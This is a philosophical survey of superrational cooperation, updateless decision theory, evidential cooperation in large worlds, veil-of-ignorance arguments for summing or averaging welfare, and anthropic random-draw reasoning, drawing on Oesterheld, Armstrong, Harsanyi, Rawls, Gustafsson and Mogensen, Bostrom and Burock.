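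Not every correlation counts towards *d*. In a case that Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who chew gum are more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because one gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Chewing gum gives some protection, so avoiding it would be a mistake. Oesterheld argues that similar reasoners are correlated in a different way, because their choices are outputs of the same kind of calculation. He therefore accepts that if you cooperate for superrational reasons, you can't infer anything from your choice about people who reject such reasons, so m is 1 in a game with 19 people who make fun of superrationality.

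Information can also break the link between your choice and other people's. Suppose a postal worker who can predict everyone's reply tells you, before you post yours, that 18 of the others will reply D and one will reply C. Your choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and you now get $7 if you reply D and $2 if you reply C. If the postal worker tells everybody something similar, they all have the same reason to switch to D. Participants would have avoided this if they had committed beforehand to replying C whatever they heard, and UDT agents avoid it without needing a prior commitment.

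Standard game theory does not include *d*, because its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a situation in which no player could gain by changing her own act while everyone else's stays fixed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, mentions several alternatives in which a player's beliefs about the others may vary with the act she is considering.

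### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong extends his theory to agents that aren't identical by letting them take part in creating the link between their decisions. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe in it, they reach decisions that make it true.

Suppose two egoists face a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe they will choose alike, each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates, so the belief is true. If both believe they will choose differently, each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then chooses the best policy given that linking.

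On this account, m depends partly on what the agents are willing to believe. But Armstrong notes that one can also describe causal decision theory as accepting a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will choose as if the decisions were independent. Two egoists who believe this will defect, and neither will find evidence of a mistake. Since several beliefs would confirm themselves, an egoist can't use self-confirmation to choose among them.

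Differences between agents also limit what they can correctly believe. Armstrong returns to the coupon that pays £1 on tails, and supposes that the agents serve a common cause but that each has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing the coupon 5p more, perhaps because it likes the colour. They can safely assume that they will decide alike at prices below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices, making the assumption can cause it to be false, because an agent that likes the colour might buy while one that doesn't would refuse. If they don't assume it, neither buys, so they do decide alike.

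A more serious difficulty is that agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation. Two identical agents following the same strategy can't gain at each other's expense, at least in expectation. Armstrong admits that for other agents the choice becomes a negotiation, and that his theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing the gains. He assumes such a method exists but doesn't specify one, since the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't require it.

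Oesterheld's cake example shows how much this leaves open. Three people who reason alike can post cake to one another but can't talk. The first values a vanilla cake at 2 and a strawberry cake at 1, and has one of each. The second values strawberry at 4 and vanilla at 1, and has three vanilla cakes. The third values both at 1 and has one strawberry cake. They therefore start with cake worth 3, 3 and 1 to them. One exchange would raise this to 5, 4 and 2. Another, in which the second person gets both strawberry cakes and the other two get two vanilla cakes each, would raise it to 4, 8 and 2. Everyone prefers either exchange to none, but the first person prefers the 5, 4, 2 exchange and the second prefers the other. They can't work out which exchange to choose just from knowing that they reason alike.

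Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each the same expected gain. He concedes that it is unclear how to measure these gains. He also finds that, once the three people know who owns which cakes, no set of weights reliably leaves all of them better off.

Not knowing one's position can make agreement easier. In another of his examples, two people will each get control of a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, with equal probability. Each can send some cake to themselves or 20 percent more to the other. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other does the reverse. Suppose sending it to yourself yields one cake. If both send everything to whoever prefers the flavour, that person gets 2.2 cakes, so the policy is worth ½ × 2.2 × 2 = 2.2 to each of them in advance. Keeping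 one's own cake is worth only 1.5. But if the cake is vanilla, the person who prefers strawberry gets nothing under the policy, when she could have kept a cake worth 1 to her, so she will want to renegotiate if she updates on the flavour.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Players who share one utility function don't need to bargain. Suppose each carries out her part of the joint policy with the highest expected utility. If one player departs from it while the rest continue, the result is another joint policy, whose expected utility can't be higher, so she has no reason to depart. Universal UDT is therefore a Nash equilibrium in such games, and it gives everyone the best expected result available.

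The proof covers players who share only a goal, such as Psy-Kosh's ten people, as well as players who are copies of one another. A problem remains when several joint policies tie for best, as they do for Dai's two numbered copies. Exact copies will break the tie in the same way, but players who merely share a goal might not.

An altruist who adds up welfare hardly needs to think about m. In the example with 101 observers, her gift costs 1 unit and creates 3, so it has a net value of 2 to her whether or not anyone else gives. Egoists do not share a utility function. If all 101 give, each gains 2 units. If one keeps her unit while the rest give, she gains 3 instead of 2, and the other 100 each get 0.03 less. Universal giving is therefore not a Nash equilibrium for egoists, and they can sustain it only if they believe their choices are correlated.

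By contrast, egoists who each have an equal chance of being any of the 101 observers value a policy at the average welfare of all the observers. They therefore share a utility function until they find out who they are and update.

Sometimes egoists can carry out the best joint policy without a common goal, because it doesn't require anyone to give something up for the others. In Oesterheld's version of another Hofstadter puzzle, a trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises $1 billion to each person who replies, provided that exactly five do. If nothing distinguishes the 20, the best policy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which wins the money about 20 percent of the time. If the letters are numbered 1 to 20, everyone can adopt the policy of replying only if their number is 5 or lower, which guarantees the prizes. The person with number 17 gets nothing but has no reason to cheat,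 because a sixth reply would cancel the prizes.

### Agents too far away to meet

Oesterheld argues that the universe, or a multiverse, is probably large enough to contain a great many agents who think about such problems as we do, even though we can never interact with them. The idea is now usually called *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the title of the Effective Altruism Forum's page about it.

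Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit by her own values, or build a society rich in art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art may live among plenty of art and a great deal of neglected suffering. If both think alike, and each concludes that she should promote the other's values when she gives up little by her own, both do much better than if each pursues only her own.

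Oesterheld illustrates the size of the effect with n agents whose decisions always agree. Each can create b units for her own values, or B units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the n. If everyone takes the second option, each agent has a *k*/n chance of benefiting from each of n choices, so she expects

n × (*k*/n) × B = *k*B

She should therefore help others whenever *k*B is greater than b, and her own values get no special priority. Agents who never cooperate don't affect the calculation, and Oesterheld allows that they might make up 99.99 percent of all agents. If a billion others remain, and her cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, she can expect 10 million more cooperators.

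The earlier result doesn't apply here because the observers in the invented example divide each gift, so outsiders use up most of it. If it did apply, q would be at most 0.0001 and an egoist should keep her unit. Oesterheld's agents have values that a single change in the world can satisfy for everyone who holds them. Reducing suffering, for example, serves the values of everyone who cares about suffering, however many of them there are. If every gift is worth *v* to you, giving is worth (m − 1)*v* − c, which depends on the number of observers who reason as you do, not on their share of the total.

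This argument is reasonable for people who care about what happens in places they will never see, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary egoist. Oesterheld says cooperators must care about states of the world, and not just their own mental states, including what happens where the other cooperators live. Nothing a distant agent does can add to an egoist's welfare, so *v* is zero for her, and she has no reason to help distant agents even if a billion of them reason as she does. On Earth other people can help her, but Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality usually fail there, because we have much better evidence about what people will do than our own choices provide. An egoist would have a stronger reason to care about distant observers if she might be one of them.

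In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts the argument even for people with wider concerns. He suggests that agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. If so, the agents who choose as you do already want what you want, and there is little to trade. Oesterheld answers this kind of doubt by arguing that agents with almost any values can use the same decision theory, so that even pure sadists could cooperate superrationally to get more hours of torture.

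How much these correlations matter depends partly on empirical facts that nobody can check. But DiGiovanni's point is weaker for egoists, because even exact copies compete for the same chocolate and so can gain from cooperating.

### Free riders

An egoist may still hope to collect the gifts without paying for any. Oesterheld imagines that Dennis, one of the 20 people who received the letter, would like everyone to follow the rule "reply C unless your name is Dennis", because he would be better off. But Dana, another recipient, has the same reason to exempt herself. If this reasoning persuades Dennis, it will also persuade her and the rest, and everyone will reply D and get $5.

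This is a good reply to Dennis if the others would also think of exempting themselves. If he knows that they chose C by simpler reasoning and will never consider an exception, they will still cooperate when he defects, and he gets $43. The reply shows that people can't exploit those who reason exactly as they do, but it gives no reason to cooperate to someone who has reasoned one step further than everyone else.

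Dennis might instead try to turn himself into an agent that does the opposite of whatever the others do. Oesterheld answers that if Dennis's decisions are already correlated with theirs, his decision to alter himself will be too, and he should expect everyone to defect more. If they aren't correlated, altering himself gains him nothing over simply defecting.

Oesterheld thinks superrational cooperators can safely exclude outsiders who take gifts but don't cooperate on this basis, since every cooperator can follow the same rule without excluding herself. He warns against excluding anyone else. Suppose a powerful civilisation is considering destroying a weak one for its resources. If civilisations reason alike, a stronger one may be making the same decision about the powerful civilisation. The powerful civilisation should therefore spare the weak one, even though the weak one can do nothing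 in return.

That argument fails for a civilisation that knows it is the strongest. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) describes the same problem for theories that base morality on an agreement selfish people would sign. A king can oppress many people and almost nobody can oppress him, so he has no reason to sign. John Rawls's solution is for people to make the agreement behind a veil of ignorance.

Oesterheld's "donation ladder" is a numerical version of the king's position. The players form a long list, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. If nobody knows their place on the list, each has a reason to give, because the player before them will probably make the same choice. If they know their places, player 1 keeps the $2 because there is nobody before her to give her anything. Player 2 foresees this and keeps hers too, and so on down the list. One person's selves at different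 times form a similar ladder. Someone who cares only about her present experience can benefit her later selves, but only her earlier selves could have benefited her.

Oesterheld says that updateless players would all give, even if they knew their places. For egoists this depends on what their prior treats as uncertain. Even if all the other players copy player 1, none of them can pay her, so if she was always going to be player 1, her best policy is to keep the $2. If the list has 100 places and her prior gives her an equal chance of each, a policy of giving is worth 99/100 × $5 = $4.95 to her, so she should give.

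## Whether to maximise the sum or the average

An egoist who has an equal chance of each place on the donation ladder values a policy at the average of what the players receive. An altruist who adds up the payments ranks the policies in the same order, because the ladder has 100 places whatever the players do. But if a policy can change how many people exist, the sum and the average can rank policies differently, and it's no longer clear whether the egoist should imitate an altruist who maximises the sum or one who maximises the average.

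### Harsanyi's chooser

The reasoning is older than UDT. Two economists, William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953, independently imagined someone who compares societies without knowing which place in them is hers. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's argument that a person's impersonal preferences, if rational, must rank societies by the arithmetic mean of everyone's utility. This mean is the expected utility of someone with "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". For example, if one policy gives three people 2, 5 and 11 units of utility and another gives them 5 each, she prefers the first, because it offers her 6 on average.

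The updateless argument also begins with a self-interested chooser who has equal chances, but its conclusion is about what a real self-interested person should do. *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) interprets Harsanyi as concerned with what it means to make a moral judgement at all. His chooser is hypothetical, so a rich woman can agree that the chooser would tax her, and that this settles what is morally best, and still vote for her own interests. Under UDT, if the argument for altruism succeeds, she makes a mistake by her own selfish standards when she votes against the tax.

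Harsanyi's chooser also decides for a whole society, whereas a UDT agent's policy governs only those who reason as the agent does. Harsanyi's chooser compares ways of treating a fixed set of people, while a UDT agent may face policies that affect whether some people exist.

### Rawls's objections to equal chances

John Rawls put people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" but expected them to choose differently, insisting on equal basic liberties and allowing economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) observes that people who thought they were equally likely to be anyone would expect to do better under a principle that maximises average utility. Much of the debate is therefore about whether Rawls can justify denying them those probabilities.

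Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejects equal chances because nothing that the people behind the veil know about their society supports them. They would have to rely on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats the possible cases as equally probable when there is no evidence. Laplace used it for a draw from one of two urns with different mixtures of red and black balls. If you don't know which urn you have, you start by giving each a probability of 1/2. Rawls thinks that people behind the veil would disregard such probabilities because their choice is momentous, they want it to look responsible to their descendants, and his principles offer them a safe alternative.

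Rawls also considers whether equal chances could have a factual basis. The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for policy, because each person's gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls replies that gains and losses would even out only if people moved between social positions at random, or if policy were a long run of small, independent decisions whose benefits fell evenly. But real decisions can have large and lasting effects. Abolishing tariffs on imported food, for example, may permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers.

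Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that Rawls's alternative, the maximin rule, leads to absurd decisions because it judges each option only by its worst outcome. It ranks a society in which everyone has 10 units above one in which a single person in a million has 9 and everyone else has 100. This is a strong objection to maximin, but it doesn't explain why you should assume an equal chance of being each person, and an updateless egoist still needs that explanation.

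Rawls also objects that the utilities here come from different people's preferences, and the chooser has no aims of her own by which to compare them. In an ordinary expected-utility calculation, they all come from the chooser's own preferences. You can judge how well your own plans would go if you had someone else's income, but Rawls thinks you can't judge the worth of their whole situation, including their character and aims, without knowing your own aims. This isn't a problem for Beauty and Snow White, who want the same things, but it's much harder to avoid if the equal chances cover every observer. Rawls allows that a utilitarian could respond by measuring only primary goods, the things that every rational person wants whatever else they want, though he regards this as a major change to the theory.

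Rawls also doubts that people could keep to an agreement to maximise utility. Someone who gambled on it and ended up badly off would remember that she could have had a guaranteed minimum. This objection is more about whether people can be updateless than about which policy is best.

### A chance of never existing

*Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, an online post, compares a world of a million people who each have 10 units of welfare with a world of 100 people who each have 11. If you were sure to become a random citizen of whichever world you chose, you would choose the second, even though its total welfare is 1,100 units rather than 10 million. You would still choose it if it had only one citizen, as long as you didn't mind being alone.

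The choice can change if you might not exist. Suppose that there are two possible people and that you are equally likely to be either. One policy creates one of them at random, with 10 units of welfare. The other creates both, with 6 units each. If you are sure to exist, the first policy is worth 10 to you and the second is worth 6. If you aren't, and never existing is worth zero, the values are

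EU(create one) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

EU(create both) = 6

More generally, let there be N possible people, and let a policy create *n* of them with an average welfare of *a*. If never existing is worth *z*, the policy is worth

(*n*/N) × *a* + (1 − *n*/N) × *z* = *z* + *n*(*a* − *z*)/N

When *z* is zero, this is the total welfare *na* divided by N. Since N is the same for every policy, the policy with the largest total ranks highest. With any other *z*, the egoist counts only the amount by which each life exceeds *z*. In the example, creating one person is the better policy when *z* is above 2. An egoist who is certain to exist replaces *n*/N with 1 and so maximises the average.

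Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a blog post that favours the average, objects that the veil can't work if it has to cover the infinite set of possible people who will never exist. Infinitely many people indeed can't have equal chances that add up to one. But the size of the group, N, doesn't affect how the policies rank, so the veil can cover any finite group that includes everyone the available policies could create.

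A harder problem is how to assign a value to never existing. Gustafsson and Mogensen say it is far from clear whether comparing a life with never existing makes sense. If it doesn't, an egoist can't include a chance of never existing in the calculation, and so can't arrive at the sum this way. If it does, *z* is zero on the usual scale, where a life at zero is as good as never existing.

The two kinds of selfish Beauty in the coupon problem choose differently because only the physically selfish one might never have existed. She counts not existing as zero, so she agrees with the altruist who maximises total welfare. The psychologically selfish one exists in every world, so she agrees with the altruist who maximises the average. Since UDT sets aside even the observation that one exists, it seems to favour the sum for an egoist who identifies herself with one body.

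Armstrong doubts that a veil can cover one's own existence. Someone deliberating can be ignorant of her name, wealth and talents, but hardly of whether she exists. This is a serious difficulty for a veil that describes a person's state of mind. It is less serious for UDT, which only requires the agent to assign a probability and a value to the worlds without her, and she can do that while certain that she exists. She must still decide whether that value should be zero.

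Both answers have consequences that many people find hard to accept. If the million people in the larger world had only 0.01 units each, their total of 10,000 would still exceed the 1,100 units of the other world. Derek Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for this kind of result, in which a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. An egoist who might be any of a million possible people would also choose the larger world, because a certain life worth 0.01 is better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life worth 11, which has an expected value of only 0.0011. But this reasoning counts never existing as an outcome worth nothing to her, and it is doubtful whether she can treat it that way.

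Maximising the average can favour creating people whose lives are worse than never existing. Suppose everyone has −10 units, and a policy would create an equal number of people with −9 each. The average would rise to −9.5. An egoist who is certain to exist wants the policy because she might be one of the people with −9, but an egoist who might never exist opposes it because it makes her more likely to live a terrible life.

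### Averaging over outsiders

An altruist who averages has to decide whose welfare to include. Armstrong shows how this affects the coupon. Suppose that the averaging Beauty also cares about Ω people outside the experiment. There are then 1 + Ω people on heads and 2 + Ω on tails, and buying the coupon at price *x* is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω) − ½ × *x*/(1 + Ω)

to her. This falls to zero at a price of

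*x* = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

| Outsiders (Ω) | Top price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.66 |

As Ω grows, the price approaches 2/3, which is what an altruist who adds up welfare would pay. With many outsiders, one extra person hardly changes the number Beauty divides by, so she is in effect comparing totals. Armstrong likens this to a puzzling feature of SSA, whose answers get closer to those of SIA as the reference class grows.

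The sum and the average can still disagree in a large world if Beauty's policy creates people. In the coupon problem, the coin determines how many people exist and her policy affects only their winnings. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 outsiders with 10 units each and she can create one more person with 6 units. This adds 6 to the total but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.996.

Adding a life with welfare *w* to a population of *n* people whose average welfare is *a* changes the average by (*w* − *a*)/(*n* + 1). An altruist who maximises the average therefore favours creating a person only if that person's welfare would exceed the existing average, however good the life would be in itself. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, whether to have a child depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection.

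### A contract between generations

Gustafsson and Mogensen consider what self-interested people behind a veil would agree to if their principles determined who would exist. In their first case, the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants or save so that a second generation has a much higher standard of living. If the people choosing believe that their agreement will cause one of these outcomes, they can infer that they are the first generation, because the second generation's existence depends on their choice and their own doesn't. Saving would only make them worse off, so they choose not to save. Player 1 on the donation ladder keeps her $2 for the same reason.

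One might forbid this choice because it lets people discover which generation they are in. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that a veil should hide only what distinguishes people from one another. If the first generation leaves no descendants, everyone who ever lives belongs to it, so knowing one's generation gives no one an advantage.

Rawls and the philosopher Jane English suggested that people should choose a savings principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. The first generation can pass this test without saving, because nobody came before it. In a later generation, a person who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have saved in whatever peculiar way led to her birth, but this wouldn't make their way of saving just.

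Gustafsson and Mogensen propose instead that the people behind the veil treat their agreement as evidence of which principle governs their society, rather than as its cause. They use evidential decision theory, so they choose the principle they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. They also assume, as Rawls does, that all generations comply with the principle. Agreeing to save is therefore evidence that earlier generations saved for them. It is also evidence that a second generation exists, so they can no longer conclude that they belong to the first. Because they already know that they exist, learning about their ancestors' savings cannot make their existence more likely.

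This resembles UDT, except that the people in this contract keep the knowledge that they exist, so they don't need to put a value on never existing.

They still need to decide how likely they are to belong to a generation that might not exist. In the second case, the first generation gets 5 units if it doesn't save. If it saves, it gets only 1, and there is a 50 percent chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three ways of assigning the chances:

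| How the chances are assigned | Saving | Not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of each possible generation, given that it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | 5 |
| Equal chances of every position that might arise | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | 5 |
| Even odds on what happens, then equal chances of each generation that exists | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

The calculation in the second row counts the first generation twice, once with descendants and once without. It corresponds to answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and the third row corresponds to answering 1/2. An altruist who adds up welfare would save, because the expected total is 7.5 if the first generation saves and 5 if it doesn't.

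Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that people behind the veil would use the third method, which maximises the expected average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Each generation should then save when doing so raises that average. In the second case, saving raises it only if the second generation has more than a 2/3 chance of existing. Under this principle, it can also be better to have no descendants. If the first generation would have 10 units either way and a second would have 9, the second would lower the average to 9.5, so the people choosing would prefer that it never exist.

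### Whether an updateless agent must average

The first method in the table gives a possible person the same weight however unlikely that person is to exist. Since a vast number of people might exist in the far future, their interests would overwhelm everyone else's. Making terrible future lives less likely also wouldn't matter, unless a policy made them impossible. However, Gustafsson and Mogensen reject this method mainly because it can lead people to follow a plan that is worse for everyone.

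In their example, the first generation chooses between two routes before an event that has a 50% chance of happening. The lower route gives it 2 units if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't. The upper route gives it 11 units if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen on the upper route, the first generation can then either take 3 units and have no descendants, or take 7 and have descendants who get 1.

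Anyone who reaches this choice and uses the first method will prefer to have descendants, since (7 + 1)/2 = 4 is more than 3. The people choosing a route foresee this, so they value the upper one at ((7 + 11)/2 + 1)/2 = 5 and the lower one at (2 + 10)/2 = 6, and take the lower. Yet they could have taken the upper route and had no descendants. The first generation would then have got 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10, and nobody else would have existed under either plan. The second method has the same problem in a similar example, but the third never does.

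This is a good argument against the first two methods for people who decide one step at a time, but a UDT agent compares whole plans at the start. By the first method, taking the upper route and having no descendants is worth (3 + 11)/2 = 7, more than either of the other plans, so a UDT agent would choose that plan and carry it out. In the example against the second method, the best plan is worth 10 and the plan people follow when they decide step by step is worth 9, so a UDT agent would avoid the mistake there too. If the same people exist under two plans and one plan is better for all of them whatever happens, all three methods rank it higher when the agent compares whole plans.

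Gustafsson and Mogensen also object that the second method can favour an option under which each generation does worse, given that it exists. But they show that the third method can do the same. Suppose option A gives the first generation 6 units and the second generation 2, while option B has even odds of producing two generations with 1 unit each or the first generation alone with 9. The third method favours B, because its expected average is 5 and A's is 4. Yet under B the first generation expects 5 units instead of 6, and the second generation, if it exists, gets 1 instead of 2.

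They don't think this should trouble the people choosing, because the option affects how likely each person is to belong to each generation. Each person has a 1/2 chance of being in the first generation under the first option and a 3/4 chance under the second. This defence is reasonable, but it also works for the second method, which makes these chances depend on the option too. Neither objection therefore shows that an updateless egoist should use the third method, so she needs another reason to prefer the average to the alternatives.

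Gustafsson and Mogensen recognise that average utilitarianism has implications that many people find morally unacceptable. These don't trouble the people behind the veil, who are only trying to do well for themselves, but they might be a reason to reject the idea of basing justice on such a contract. The same is true of the case for altruism from equal chances. An egoist who is certain to exist has no reason to mind that her policy would create miserable people to raise the average, but most altruists would refuse to follow that policy.

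## Whether anyone is a random draw from all observers

An egoist who averages over everyone she might be treats her identity as the result of a lottery. Sometimes there is a real lottery, as when a coin toss picks Beauty or Snow White to be the giver. Each woman then has a 1/2 chance of paying, and even a critic of the argument for altruism can accept that. But no lottery decided that you would be born as yourself rather than as a medieval peasant. If nothing selected you, it's unclear what could give you an equal chance of being each observer.

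### Prisoners who never drew lots

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) argues that you can reason as if you were a random draw even though no process selected you. He imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with 100 cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see the outside of their own cells. Bostrom thinks each of them should be 90 percent confident of being in a blue cell, and most people he has asked agree.

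Bostrom supports this figure with bets. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win, whereas if each tosses a coin, only about 50 do. He admits that this comparison isn't enough, because a rule that assigned a colour to each prisoner by name could make all 100 win. But no prisoner could tell that rule apart from the many similar ones that assign wrong colours. If every prisoner were certain of blue, 90 would also win, but they would accept any odds.

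Suppose every prisoner assigns the same probability *p* to being in a blue cell, and will buy or sell for *p* dollars a ticket that pays $1 if their cell is blue. If *p* is 1, a bookmaker can sell them 100 tickets for $100 and pay out only $90. If *p* is 0.5, the bookmaker can buy 100 tickets from them for $50 and collect $90. A bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from the group unless *p* is 0.9.

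This argument is about the group's money, so a UDT agent who cared about the total would reach the same odds by counting cells, without any belief about which cell was hers. Bostrom adds that if the experiment were repeated many times, an individual prisoner who bet at other odds against a shrewd opponent would lose on average. That is true if the prisoners change cells between rounds, but if they stay in the same cells, the same ten people lose their bets on blue every time.

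Bostrom doesn't think it matters how the prisoners came to be in their cells. They might have drawn lots, or the laws of nature might have placed them there at the beginning of the universe. As long as a prisoner can't work out what those laws imply about her own cell, she should still be 90 percent confident that it is blue. The probability measures her ignorance and doesn't require a chance event. Bostrom also points out that if all 100 cells were blue, she could be certain that hers was, so her confidence should approach certainty as the number of blue cells rises from 90 to 99.

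An example from the philosopher John Leslie extends the reasoning to people who live at different times. An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the earlier century, three win and 5,000 lose. If you reason as though you were drawn at random from all the recipients, your probability of being in the later century is 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9 percent.

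Bostrom then lets the number of people vary. In his version of the incubator, one result of the coin toss produces a single man with a black beard, and the other produces two men, one with a black beard and one with a white. Each man wakes in the dark. Without SIA, he starts by giving the single-man result a probability of 1/2. When the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black, this rises to

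½ × 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3

Bostrom argues that the man's black beard tells him something about the coin, even though there was going to be a black-bearded man in either case. A white beard would have proved that there were two men, so a black one must count at least slightly against there being two. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because the last ½ in the formula, his chance of having the black beard if there are two men, already comes from treating him as a random draw.

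### "How could I have been a 16th century human?"

Many people object that they could not have been anyone else, and Bostrom agrees that they might be right. But reasoning as if you were a random draw is only a way of assigning probabilities on given information. It doesn't require a possible world in which you are Leonardo da Vinci, or a "time-travelling stochastic stork" that delivers souls to bodies.

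Mark Greenberg objects that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, which would exclude everyone who isn't alive now from the random draw. Bostrom answers that although you must be alive whenever you think about the matter, you can still be wrong about what time it is, as the people with emeralds can be.

Others object that we know too much about ourselves to count as random. Bostrom replies that a ball drawn at random from an urn of numbered balls is still a random sample after you have seen its number, or even examined it under a microscope. A woman on the Stockholm underground with a Swedish passport in her pocket shouldn't conclude that she is probably American because there are more Americans. But if she didn't know which country was larger, finding that she was Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was.

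These replies defend a claim about belief, which isn't enough for an egoist. Suppose she knows that she is Beauty. The argument for altruism asks her to give weight to how she would have fared as Snow White, but Bostrom's assumption doesn't commit her to the view that she could have been Snow White. She could still choose by the probabilities she would have had before she knew her name. UDT agents do something similar when Omega bets on the trillionth digit of pi. The digit could not have been different, but an agent that settled its policy before knowing the digit still gives weight to the answer that turned out to be impossible. So even if Beauty could never have been Snow White, that alone doesn't rule out equal weights.

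An important difference, however, is that whether the digit is even affects what Omega does, while whether "I" refers to Beauty or Snow White changes nothing else in the world. UDT's prior assigns probabilities to whole histories of the world.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a related objection. To treat yourself as a random draw, you have to assume both that you could have been another observer and that you can't distinguish your experience from theirs. Burock argues that ordinary probability theory gives no reason to count two truly indistinguishable outcomes as two, and compares them to 1,000 marbles that nobody can tell apart.

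This comparison is only partly convincing. If a bag holds 999 identical white marbles and one black one, a blind draw will produce a white marble 99.9 percent of the time, so the number of identical things can affect a probability. Burock could reply that the number matters only because someone draws a marble, and that nobody draws observers. But Bostrom's prisoners also differ from one another in the way that matters to their bets, since anyone in the corridor can see which of them are in blue cells.

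### Green balls and lost robots

Burock's main complaint is that random-draw reasoning is not specific to observers. He replaces the people in Leslie's example with balls. One group contains three green balls and another contains 5,000. You have a green ball and don't know which group it came from. Most people will say the larger group, and the calculation again gives that answer a probability of 5,000/5,003. Burock neither defends nor rejects the general rule behind this. He thinks the real problem is how to assign probabilities when an unknown process has picked something, and that this problem is the same for people and balls.

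Statisticians have long studied cases in which the process is known. Suppose that the gaps between buses are either 8 or 16 minutes long and that the two lengths are equally common. If you arrive at a random time, you are twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one. Your average wait is therefore ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 4, or about 6.7 minutes, which is longer than the 6 minutes you would get by halving the average gap.

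How something is selected affects where it probably came from. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds 100. If someone tosses a coin to choose a box and then shows you a marble from it, each box is equally likely to be the source. If they instead pick one marble at random from all 101, the chance that it came from the fuller box is 100/101. Burock argues that SIA treats observers like marbles picked the second way, when the first way is the better model. Only one possible universe is actual, and the thought experiments guarantee that you will exist in it, so your existence is no evidence of how many other observers there are.

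Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty would deny that her existence was guaranteed, because on heads the machine might have created only Snow White. Burock's argument therefore works better for someone who, like the psychologically selfish Beauty, thinks she exists in every world. The argument also matters less when the number of people is fixed, because with only one box, both procedures give every marble the same chance. So it is more relevant to the choice between the sum and the average than to the equal chances in Dai's copying case.

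Burock also thinks that people who reason as if they were random draws face a dilemma. If being an observer depends irreducibly on first-person experience, nobody can identify and count other people's experiences. If it depends on what a system does with information, ordinary statistics can handle it, and car navigation systems may count as observers too. He imagines researchers switching on two robots on different floors of an unfamiliar library. One finds a map marked "You are here" and stores the location in its model of itself. Burock argues that the robot can use the word "you" to locate itself without any special first-person fact.

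That seems right, but the robot still had to do something before it found the map. Suppose its designer has to choose one search routine for both robots. If she wants both to get out, she can compare routines by adding up how well each would perform on the two floors. She doesn't need a probability that either robot is on a given floor, because she knows there is one on each. A UDT agent who cares about both robots is in the same position. A robot that cared only about its own escape would have to decide how much weight to give each floor.

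### Keeping to one point of view

The LessWrong user dadadarren (2020), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, thinks there is no correct weight. On this view, you can reason from your own perspective, where "I" is given, or from an impartial one, where all observers are treated alike and none is "I". Either is legitimate as long as you keep to it for the whole argument. Dadadarren compares this to geometry, where you can't prove a theorem in one system of axioms and then use it in another.

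According to dadadarren, self-locating probabilities mix the first-person and impartial perspectives. The two perspectives differ, for example, when you ask why your parents married. From your own perspective, it is enough to say that you wouldn't be here to ask if they hadn't. Someone asking impartially wants to know how they met and their reasons for marrying. "The probability that I am the original and not the copy" needs the impartial perspective to treat both people equally, and the first-person perspective to pick out one of them as "I". The probability that a randomly chosen observer is the original makes sense, but it is a fact about a method of choosing, and you were not chosen by that method.

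Probabilities that come from an actual process are acceptable. If one lane of a road has more cars, it moves more slowly, and a driver who doesn't know which lane is slower can conclude that she is probably in it. The inference works because she and the other drivers went through the same process, so it would hold even if the others were pigs.

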